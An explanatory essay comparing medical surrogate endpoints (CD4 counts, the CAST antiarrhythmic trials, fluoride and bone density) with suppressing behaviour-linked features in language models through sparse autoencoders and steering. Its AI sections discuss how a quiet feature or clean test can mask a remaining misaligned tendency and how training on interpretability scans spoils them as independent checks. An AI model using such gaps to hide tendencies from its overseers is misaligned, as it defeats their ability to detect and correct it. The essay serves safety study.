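# Surrogate endpoints and symptomatic treatment in medicine as lessons for suppressing model behaviors

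## Markers, outcomes, symptoms and model features

Doctors often judge a treatment by a measurement, such as blood pressure or bone density, because the event they want to prevent, such as a stroke or a broken hip, may be years away. This saves time and money, but some drugs have corrected the measurement while the patients who took them died sooner. Other treatments address only the effects of a disease and not its cause, which is the right approach for some diseases. Developers of AI models now face a similar choice. They can find patterns inside a model that accompany a bad behavior and turn those patterns down without undoing the training that produced them. Experience in medicine offers some guidance on when such a fix is good enough, but applying it requires distinguishing between markers, outcomes, symptoms and model features.

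### The medical terms

A marker is a measured sign that accompanies a disease, such as a high thermometer reading in someone with an infection. An outcome is what treatment is meant to change. Medicine usually follows Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in defining it as a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. One outcome for people with high blood pressure is whether they later have a stroke.

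Temple defines a surrogate endpoint as a laboratory measurement or physical sign used as a substitute for an outcome of that kind, in the expectation that a therapy's effect on the surrogate will also appear in the outcome. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* gives the example of antibody levels after a vaccination, which are a surrogate for protection against the disease.

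The upstream cause is what produced the problem, such as the virus behind a cold. Symptomatic treatment relieves or corrects an effect but leaves that cause in place. Paracetamol, for example, eases the aches and lowers the fever while the virus runs its course. It can also cause masking, which is the loss of a sign that the illness persists. If a patient takes paracetamol an hour before seeing a doctor, the thermometer shows a normal temperature even though the patient is still ill.

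That tablet lowers the patient's temperature, which is a marker, and relieves aching, which is an outcome because it is part of how the patient feels. A symptom can therefore matter in itself, not only as a stand-in for something more important. In a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Presentation by Thomas Fleming* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming gave the example of a painkiller for people close to death from cancer. Survival matters enormously to them, but pain relief is the right measure of whether the painkiller works. *Informed decision-making*, a review of the statistics of surrogates, uses the term "intermediate endpoint" for in-between measures, such as how often a patient has chest pain or how far the patient can walk, that may be worth improving even if the patient lives no longer.

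### Why a good correlate can be a bad surrogate

The standard account of how surrogates fail is *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), in which Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A marker can correlate closely with a disease across patients and still not show how a treatment will affect the disease. For a surrogate to work, the treatment's effect on the marker has to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation.

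The CD4 count measures the immune cells that HIV destroys. It falls as the disease advances, so researchers wanted to use it to judge drugs. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large trials. The count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in six of the eight where it did not. A good CD4 result was therefore nearly as common with an ineffective drug as with an effective one.

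They gave four possible reasons for failures like this, and each one is a small causal story.

The marker may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. If the disease changes the marker but causes the outcome by a separate route, changing the marker won't change the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have low CD4 counts are more likely to pass the virus to the baby. Giving the mother interleukin-2 raises her count, but Fleming said in the Institute of Medicine talk that this has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus reaches the baby.

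A disease may also cause the outcome through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the marker. The marker then improves, but the outcome can still occur. Fleming's example was a gut bacterium that resists the antibiotic vancomycin and can get into the blood. Researchers proposed judging a drug by whether it cleared the bacterium from the gut. But the bacterium also lives on the skin, so a patient could still get a bloodstream infection from there after the drug cleared the gut.

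A treatment can also improve the outcome through a path that bypasses the marker, or while changing the marker too little for the test to detect. Researchers who measured only the marker would then reject a drug that works.

Finally, the treatment may change the marker as intended but also harm or help the patient through a route unrelated to the disease process. This is called an off-target effect. Fleming's example was epoetin, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, in patients with kidney failure. Within each arm of a trial, every ten-point rise in hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by almost ten points more than the standard dose did, so at least a quarter fewer deaths would have been expected. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher. Fleming attributed the excess to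 off-target effects, probably including blood clotting. The best-known example of an off-target effect is the use of antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack.

Fleming and DeMets thought off-target effects were usually "the most plausible explanation" when a surrogate endpoint failed. They called these effects insidious because people often don't anticipate or recognize them. A researcher who worries about a second disease path can study the disease, but an off-target effect comes from the drug and may appear in an organ that nobody is examining. Fleming and DeMets said they were speculating when they matched particular failures to particular reasons, since even in hindsight nobody fully understood the causal paths. Their ranking is the judgment of two experienced trialists rather than a measured frequency.

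A marker can mislead even when it lies on the only causal path to the outcome and the drug has no other effects. The trial may understate the drug's benefit if the marker measurement is noisy, or overstate it if the drug's effect on the marker is real but small or brief.

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming warned in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that a surrogate that is valid for one class of drugs may fail for another, and sometimes for a second drug in the same class. Each drug has its own off-target effects, so evidence about the marker from older drugs cannot rule out such effects in a new one.

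### Interferon gamma, where the marker missed a real benefit

Chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder of the white blood cells that swallow microbes, illustrates the opposite of the error people usually fear. Healthy cells kill the microbes they swallow with a burst of superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. In patients with the disease, this burst is missing or very weak, so the swallowed bacteria survive and cause repeated severe infections.

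Laboratory work had suggested that interferon gamma, a signalling protein of the immune system, could partly restore the burst, so superoxide production and bacterial killing were the obvious things to measure. The first plan for the trial kept patients on placebo only long enough to measure those two markers because, Fleming recalled, nobody wanted to give half the children three placebo injections a week for long. Before the trial began, the investigators decided that this concern was outweighed by the risk that the markers might be misleading, and they redesigned the trial to run for up to a year and count serious infections.

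*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reported the results for 128 patients. Of the 63 on interferon, 14 had a serious infection, meaning one that needed a hospital stay and antibiotics by injection or drip. Of the 65 on placebo, 30 did. Counting repeat infections, the interferon group had 20 and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly. Fleming and DeMets say the rate of serious infections fell by 70%, which Fleming's talk links to the trial's early results. The final counts give about 63% fewer infections per patient. By either figure the drug was effective, but the original short trial would have led to its rejection. The FDA later approved it.

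More than thirty years later, the mechanism is still unclear. According to *How I Treat* (2026), a clinical review of the disease, later studies found that interferon did not increase the activity of the superoxide-making enzyme in most patients. In *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function*, Ambruso, Briones and colleagues (2025) drew blood from nine patients before a course of the drug and again after the first and fourth doses. Superoxide rose little or not at all, but gene and protein activity changed in ways that could help the cells resist infection without it. They also cite Kuhns and colleagues, who used a more sensitive test and found that all 227 patients they examined had at least a trace of the oxygen burst, and that patients with more of it lived longer.

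Superoxide production does correlate with survival across patients, yet measuring it did not reveal the drug's effect. Ambruso and colleagues also report that interferon stimulates the burst somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with the review's account. The 1991 test may have been too coarse to detect a small but important change, or the drug may have helped patients without changing superoxide production. Both explanations fit the same reason Fleming and DeMets give for why surrogate endpoints fail.

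### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, and it revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next piece. These numbers are the model's activations, and *h* denotes the list at one layer. Most of these numbers do not stand for a single idea. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found a few neurons with a clear meaning and many that responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept, which the researchers called superposition.

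Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept or behavior is present. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these directions. It is a small second network that takes *h*, rewrites it as a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *f*:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  
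ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the classic version, training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity in *f*, so the network learns to reconstruct each *h* from a few nonzero entries. Each entry of *f* is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction, *d*.

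Because this procedure doesn't supply meanings, people or another AI model name each feature after reading the passages that make it most active. Each name is therefore an interpretation of examples. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model of its time, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the catalogue is very incomplete.

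Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model runs:

h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A negative α suppresses the feature. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, so the old behavior can return as soon as the steering stops. Developers can also suppress a feature during training by penalizing its activity, which does change the weights.

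Steering a model in both directions along a feature is a useful test of whether the feature causes a behavior. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a feature whose direction produced bad behavior when added to a normal model and reduced bad behavior when subtracted from models that had learned it. A feature that passes this test is on a causal path to the behavior, which addresses the first of Fleming and DeMets's reasons why surrogates fail. The test does not rule out other paths to the behavior or other effects of steering.

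Some other effects of steering are close to certain because feature directions overlap. If *e* is the direction of a second feature, steering along *d* also shifts the model's activation along *e*, by α times the overlap *d·e*. A model with more features than dimensions cannot keep all of them at right angles, so some overlaps are not zero. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice. OpenAI noted that when its researchers steered hard enough to produce bad behavior, the answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off, and that steering with a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with further training.

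### Matching the terms

| Medicine | AI models |
|---|---|
| Marker | A feature's activity, or a score on a test |
| Outcome | How the model behaves in real use |
| Upstream cause | The training data and rewards that taught the behavior |
| Symptomatic treatment | Feature suppression that leaves those data and rewards as they were |
| Off-target effect | A change in other behavior or abilities by a route other than the feature |
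| Masking | A quiet feature or a clean test while the tendency remains |

Researchers have already compared test scores to markers. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, applies the clinical theory of surrogates to companies that change an AI product because a test score went up. Its running example is a customer-support assistant. The score records whether an AI judge rates a reply as resolving the customer's problem, and the outcome is whether the customer then goes seven days without coming back or needing a human.

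As a public illustration, Schultzberg used 183 old experiments in which a website had tried different headlines on the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was clicks. The ratings were precise, but the effect of a new headline on the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in its effect on clicks. Schultzberg made use of the mismatch between clarity and clicks, so the figure doesn't estimate how good AI test scores generally are. It does show that a precisely measured marker can still be the wrong one.

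A drug has to work through the body before a CD4 count changes, so a better count is at least evidence that the drug did something. Steering changes the feature directly. When a developer subtracts *d* and then finds that the feature is less active, the lower reading is a direct result of the subtraction and is no evidence about behavior. Amodei's essay compares looking inside a model to a brain scan that a doctor orders before prescribing a drug and repeats afterward. A footnote raises a related worry, that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what such scans find because doing so destroys the scans' value as an independent check.

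### The objection that models have no healthy state

Disease may be the wrong analogy for bad behavior in an AI model. It suggests that health is the default and that the body will recover once a doctor removes whatever disturbs it. A model has no such default. Its weights are random numbers before training, and nothing in training guarantees a good result. In the standard AI safety example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, and it could do this with every part working perfectly.

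The premise is right, but the comparison with surrogate endpoints rests on a causal structure rather than on health. Someone intervenes on a system, reads a marker, cares about an outcome, and may have missed a path between them. Fleming and DeMets's four reasons would apply just as well to a thermostat or a school exam. Medical researchers can choose an outcome that matters to patients without defining a natural state, and a developer can likewise choose the behavior that matters to users and to the people a model affects.

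*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) borrows much more from medicine and defends this on similar grounds, arguing that the two fields share a structure and that the comparison doesn't require believing models are alive. The paper names syndromes and temperament types for models, and concedes that its section on treatment is entirely theoretical. Jeong holds that no temperament is pathological in itself, and that a trait becomes a disorder only if it appears across many contexts, does not adjust to the situation, measurably impairs the model's work and does harm. This definition bears on the objection because it is based on consequences and needs no healthy original for comparison.

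The objection still has some force in one respect. Paracetamol is a reasonable treatment for a cold partly because the immune system is clearing the virus. A model with fixed weights does not recover on its own, so a developer who suppresses a feature cannot count on the cause going away. However, as Jeong points out, a developer can copy the model and suppress the feature in only one copy, while a doctor cannot copy a patient.

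## Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because people with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs reduced deaths among these patients. The drugs suppressed the beats, but two of them more than doubled the death rate compared with placebo.

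### Why doctors suppressed the extra beats

In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood, and the muscle that dies turns to scar. Many survivors then have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and interrupt the normal rhythm. Patients often don't notice them. But Fleming and DeMets report that people with ventricular arrhythmias had an almost four times higher risk of cardiac death, mostly from sudden death.

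The cardiologist James Maloney wrote in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that the extra beats predicted death independently of the ejection fraction, the share of a ventricle's blood that each beat pumps out. This suggested that they were more than a sign of a weak heart. It was also plausible that they caused some of the deaths. Sudden death often comes from ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood, and an extra beat can set it off.

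Three newer drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. By 1989 the FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for less severe ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also prescribed them beyond these approved uses. According to Maloney, both drugs became extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats, and advertisements in medical journals played down the danger that the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the CAST results came out.

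Nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review that found no evidence in the existing trials that the drugs lowered the death rate. Some trials had suggested that such drugs were lethal, but their results went unreported for commercial reasons. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, though apparently not by suppressing extra beats.

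### A trial of patients in whom the drugs had worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored CAST. It first ran a pilot study with 500 patients to check that drugs could suppress the beats safely, and the full trial began enrolling in 1987. According to the institute's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder and an ejection fraction of 55% or less, or 40% or less if the heart attack was at least 90 days old. The investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused severe symptoms. Those enrolled had mild symptoms or none, so the main benefit the drugs could offer them was a longer life.

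Every eligible patient then went through a run-in phase. Patients took the drugs openly, with no placebo group, while the investigators looked for one that cut the extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 (75%) had reached the target and been randomly assigned to active drug or placebo.

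This meant that the drugs had already improved the marker in every patient the trial compared. If the investigators had randomized everyone, a defender of the drugs could have argued that any extra deaths were among patients whose beats had not responded. For a language model, the equivalent would be to find the prompts on which steering reliably suppresses a feature, then compare the model's behavior on those prompts with and without steering.

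The run-in also meant that the trial could miss early harm, because patients who died or could not tolerate the drugs during it never entered the randomized comparison.

It also selected patients who were likely to live longer anyway. The investigators later found that patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and still about a third fewer after adjusting for other differences between the groups. This may explain why Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found an unusually low rate of arrhythmic death in the placebo group. The rate matched that of survivors in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia.

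A doctor without a placebo group could easily have misread this pattern. Patients who responded to the drug would have outlived those who did not, and the drug would have seemed to be the reason.

### The deaths on encainide and flecainide

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find more deaths on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average. Of 730 patients on either drug, 33 had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). In total, 56 patients had died on the drugs and 22 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs that month.

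The final analysis covered 1,498 patients. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators divided them by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
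| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 27 of the 37 extra deaths. Most of the other extra deaths were among patients who had another heart attack and went into shock, in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood (11 deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo).

Fainting, heart failure, chest pain and nonfatal heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, so a doctor who saw only the survivors would have had little reason for concern. The deaths were also spread over the whole follow-up period, which surprised cardiologists. Pratt and Moye note that the companies' earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs showed no sign of so serious a problem. One likely reason is that sudden death is common in heart disease, so without a placebo group, a death caused by the drug looks like one caused by the disease.

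### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The interim data showed no significant excess of deaths on moricizine, so the investigators continued with that drug alone in a second trial, CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they looked for patients at higher risk, with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier, and allowed a higher dose. They also compared moricizine with placebo at the start of treatment, a phase that had been unblinded in CAST.

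That change exposed the harm. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took placebo or nothing. Under the original design, those 17 would have been lost from the trial before randomization, with no control group for comparison. Encainide and flecainide may likewise have killed patients during the first CAST run-in, in which case the trial's figures understate the harm.

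The results of the long-term phase were less clear. It included 1,155 patients whose beats moricizine had suppressed adequately and 219 whose beats it had suppressed only partly. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The investigators stopped the trial early because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because they put the chance of eventually showing a survival benefit at less than 8%. They called moricizine "not only ineffective but also harmful," but the evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks, and the later phase shows only that suppressing the beats well brought no visible benefit.

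### How a drug against arrhythmia can cause one

Doctors call it proarrhythmia when a drug meant to prevent abnormal rhythms causes them. The usual explanation for the CAST results starts with the sodium channels that encainide and flecainide block. A heartbeat spreads through the muscle as an electrical wave, which each cell passes on when sodium rushes in through these channels in its membrane. Blocking them makes a stray cell less likely to start an extra beat, but it also slows the normal wave.

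A wave normally dies out when it reaches muscle that has just fired and needs a moment to recover. In a damaged heart, however, the wave may travel around a patch of muscle that doesn't conduct and return to where it started. If the muscle there has recovered by then, the wave sets off again and can keep circling, which cardiologists call re-entry. The heart then beats very fast and may go into fibrillation. For a loop of length *L*, a wave of speed *v* and a recovery time *R*, the wave keeps going if:

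L / v > R

Suppose the loop is 10 cm long and the muscle recovers in 0.25 seconds. At 50 cm per second, the wave returns after 0.20 seconds, reaches muscle that has not yet recovered, and stops. If a drug slows the wave to 30 cm per second, it returns after 0.33 seconds, when the muscle has recovered, and continues. Slowing the wave is therefore dangerous unless the drug also lengthens the recovery time enough to compensate. In dogs with recent heart damage, flecainide slowed the wave most in muscle that was short of blood and barely changed the recovery time. In some of these dogs, researchers could trigger re-entry only after giving the drug.

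Ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, seems to make flecainide much more dangerous. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, compares dogs with acute ischemia to dogs whose heart damage had healed. In dogs with acute ischemia, flecainide caused arrhythmias, mostly fibrillation, at blood levels normal in human treatment. In dogs with healed damage, it caused arrhythmias only at concentrations about 20 times higher.

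Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, looked for the same interaction in the CAST patients. They added up sudden deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and new or worsening chest pain, counting only each patient's first event. The totals were almost identical, at 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. This pattern suggests that the drugs made episodes of ischemia fatal that patients would otherwise have survived, because killing people who would otherwise have had no event should have raised the total in the treated group. This reading assumes that the sudden deaths began with ischemia, which nobody observed directly. It also fits poorly with the 1991 finding that nonfatal heart attacks and chest pain were about equally common in both groups, although the different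 ways of counting may explain that.

Non-Q-wave heart attacks, named for their pattern on an electrocardiogram, tend to leave more living muscle that can become ischemic again. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* gives the CAST results for these patients separately. The drugs multiplied their risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7, compared with 1.7 in patients who had had the other type of heart attack. Both figures are imprecise because they come from subgroups with few deaths, but the larger increase in the non-Q-wave group also fits the ischemia explanation.

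The trial was randomized, so it shows that encainide and flecainide caused the extra deaths in these patients. Re-entry in ischemic muscle is a well-supported explanation, but it is still an inference, and the investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown. Re-entry also doesn't obviously explain the extra heart deaths that did not involve arrhythmia. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions as well as slowing its electrical wave, and the weaker contractions may have killed some patients after a new heart attack.

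CAST does not show whether the extra beats that had justified treatment contributed to any deaths. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, found that having more extra beats at the start predicted death among patients who took the drugs but not among those who took placebo. With only 26 deaths on placebo, the analysis could have missed a modest link in that group. Suppressing the beats may have been useless, or it may have helped a little while the drugs did more harm in another way.

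### An invented example

Suppose that the suppression really did help. All the numbers in this example are invented. In a year, 6% of patients with frequent extra beats die, and 2% of patients with rare ones. A drug makes the beats rare in 80% of patients who had frequent ones. If the drug affected survival only through the beats, the expected death rate would be:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

That is less than half the untreated rate of 6%. Now suppose that the drug also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk by a route that has nothing to do with extra beats:

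2.8% + 5% = 7.8%

Among 1,000 patients, 60 would die without treatment and 78 would die with it. The marker is accurate here, since suppressing the beats does prevent 32 deaths, but the drug causes 50 others.

The drug is worse than no treatment if its direct harm exceeds 3.2 points. If only half of the gap between 6% and 2% is due to the beats themselves, and the rest to the less healthy hearts of people who have them, that threshold falls to 1.6 points. Even perfect suppression could lower the death rate by at most 4 points, but the harm has no such limit. Similarly, a developer who suppresses a model's feature can at most remove the bad behavior that depends on that feature, but could damage the model's other behavior by any amount.

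The drug's harm is visible only when treated patients are compared with untreated ones. In this example, 6% of untreated patients would die, compared with 7% of treated patients who responded to the drug and 11% of those who did not. Among treated patients alone, suppression would still be associated with survival.

### How many people the drugs killed outside the trial

Popular accounts often give very large estimates of the deaths caused by antiarrhythmic drugs. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* put them at more than 50,000 in two years, as quoted by Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That would be more than 40,000 a year, well above Moore's rate.

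A rough calculation suggests that encainide and flecainide alone could not have done this. The final CAST figures show 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months. If all 200,000 people taking the drugs had faced the same risk, the drugs would have caused about 12,000 deaths a year. Many of these people had never had a heart attack and were probably at much lower risk, so the true number should be smaller.

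Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had dropped by 75%. The analysis ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

This is good evidence against the largest estimates of deaths from the new drugs, but it doesn't show that antiarrhythmic drugs as a whole did little harm. Total sales of the broader class that includes encainide and flecainide were falling slightly before CAST, so the new drugs had mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also killing people, those deaths were already part of the national trend. There is some evidence that quinidine, one of the older drugs, increased deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials in patients with atrial fibrillation,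 an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Quinidine raised the share of patients who still had a normal rhythm after a year from 25% to 50%, but it also raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. The number of deaths outside CAST remains unknown. Encainide and flecainide could plausibly have caused thousands, but not tens of thousands a year.

### Flecainide today

Encainide is no longer in use, but flecainide is still a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Under the 2023 US recommendations, as given in Guideline Central's *Management of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, doctors should not give flecainide or the related drug propafenone to anyone who has had a heart attack or has significant structural heart disease. This guidance extends the CAST result, since the trial did not test propafenone and included only people who had had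 a heart attack.

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that this goes too far. Most CAST patients joined soon after their heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries, so ischemia was probably common among them. If ischemia made the drugs lethal, patients with stable coronary disease today should be at less risk, because they usually have better blood flow to the heart.

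Recent studies give this argument some support, but none is a strong test. In one comparison described in a review by Karakasis and colleagues, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of matched patients on other antiarrhythmic drugs. A gap that large probably reflects which patients doctors chose for flecainide, as Karakasis and colleagues warn. A Mayo Clinic study found similar ten-year survival in patients with and without coronary disease, but it included only people who had taken flecainide for at least a year. It therefore missed anyone the drug killed sooner, and the average CAST patient was in the trial for only ten months.

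The largest of these studies supports continued caution for some patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Safety of 1C Antiarrhythmics in Patients With Coronary Disease* (2023) summarizes its results for thousands of patients with atrial fibrillation. Drugs of flecainide's class looked safe in people whose coronary arteries were narrowed but not obstructed. The ischemia explanation predicts harm in people with obstructed arteries, and their rate of death or other serious events on these drugs was 3.8 times the rate on sotalol, a drug of another class, though the confidence interval was wide (1.67 to 8.67).

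A randomized trial could settle the question for stable disease. One such trial, Universitaire Ziekenhuizen KU Leuven's *Flecainide Safety in Patients With Coronary Artery Disease and Atrial Fibrillation*, has a registered target of 988 patients, who will take either flecainide or an alternative (sotalol or amiodarone). It is due to finish in December 2029. Until then, the guideline's caution seems reasonable for patients who have other options.

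Suppressing extra beats does appear to treat the disease itself when the beats are so frequent that they weaken the heart muscle, because the marker is then also the cause. Karakasis and colleagues describe 20 patients with suspected disease of this kind who took flecainide or propafenone. Extra beats fell from 36% of all heartbeats to 10%, and the average ejection fraction rose from 37% to 49%. The study had no comparison group, and ejection fraction is also only a marker. But over an average of nearly four years of treatment, none of the patients died suddenly or developed a sustained ventricular arrhythmia.

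## Bone density, a marker that failed for one drug and held for others

After CAST, doctors could no longer assume that suppressing extra heartbeats with a drug would prolong life. Bone density has a more mixed record as a surrogate for fractures. It failed in a 1990 trial of sodium fluoride but has predicted the effects of other osteoporosis drugs fairly well. In December 2025, the FDA accepted it for trials of new osteoporosis drugs.

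People with osteoporosis lose bone mass and break bones easily. The disease is most common in women after menopause. Doctors diagnose it with a low-dose X-ray scan that measures bone mineral density, the amount of mineral in a given area of bone. Low density correlates strongly with fractures. The *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update*, which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health submitted to the FDA, cites a study of 9,704 older American women. The quarter with the least dense hips had about ten times as many hip fractures as the quarter with the densest. According to the foundation, density predicts fractures much better than blood pressure predicts strokes.

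### The fluoride trial

In the 1980s the main osteoporosis drugs, such as estrogen, slowed bone loss but added little new bone. Sodium fluoride raised hopes because it made the body build new bone, especially in the spine. Doctors had used it for years, but *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990), an editorial published alongside the trial, noted that until recently almost no well-controlled study had counted fractures.

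Riggs and colleagues (1990) did count fractures. They randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and broken vertebrae to take either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Everyone also took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10 to 12% at two places in the hip. It lowered density by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a bone in the forearm.

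The women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. In other bones, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Lindsay pointed out that most of these fractures on fluoride were incomplete (the bone cracked but did not break through). Complete fractures were still twice as common on fluoride as on placebo. Some of the incomplete fractures were also painful, and 11 of the 19 patients with a leg pain syndrome had one where it hurt.

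Only 135 of the 202 women completed the trial, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The very large gain in spinal density brought no visible protection against vertebral fractures, though this result doesn't show that fluoride weakened the spine.

### How bone can become denser and weaker

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains. The bone's strength also depends on the quality of that mineral and on how the bone is built. According to FNIH, density accounts for 60 to 70% of bone strength in laboratory studies, so a drug could do damage that the scan doesn't detect.

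Fluoride seems to do so in more than one way. Bone mineral is mostly hydroxyapatite crystals, and fluoride replaces some of their hydroxyl groups. The resulting tissue is denser but more brittle, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an Institute for Progress history of later research on bone density. Lindsay added that the new bone can resemble the disorganized bone of early growth more than the layered bone of an adult. The gains were also in the wrong place for some fractures. They were largest in the spongy bone of the spine, while the compact bone of the forearm lost mineral.

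An invented example shows how density and strength can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the force needed to break a bone, in newtons, is its density multiplied by a quality factor. Before treatment, the density is 70 and the quality factor is 40:

70 × 40 = 2,800

A drug raises the density to 80 but lowers the quality factor to 30:

80 × 30 = 2,400

The scan shows a 14% improvement even though the bone is 14% weaker. The drug would strengthen the bone only if the quality factor stayed above 35.

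The loss of quality is an awkward off-target effect because the new mineral that improves the scan is also of poorer quality. A large gain on the scan might therefore have reflected a large amount of weak bone.

### Lower doses and slow-release fluoride

The dose may have been part of the problem. In the letter *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, Kanis, Mallette and colleagues argued that the trial's design may have magnified fluoride's risks and minimized its benefits. Kleerekoper and colleagues had tested the same 75 mg dose in 84 women in Detroit, with similar results, so their trial couldn't rule this out. A French trial used 50 mg a day and, according to Lindsay, found no significant drop in vertebral fractures compared with standard treatments, although an analysis of the time until a new fracture favored fluoride.

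Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*. Fluoride raised spinal density without reducing vertebral fractures. Higher doses caused more fractures in other bones without reducing those in the spine. Lowering the dose therefore seems to avoid some of the harm, but on average it did not produce the benefit expected from the increase in density.

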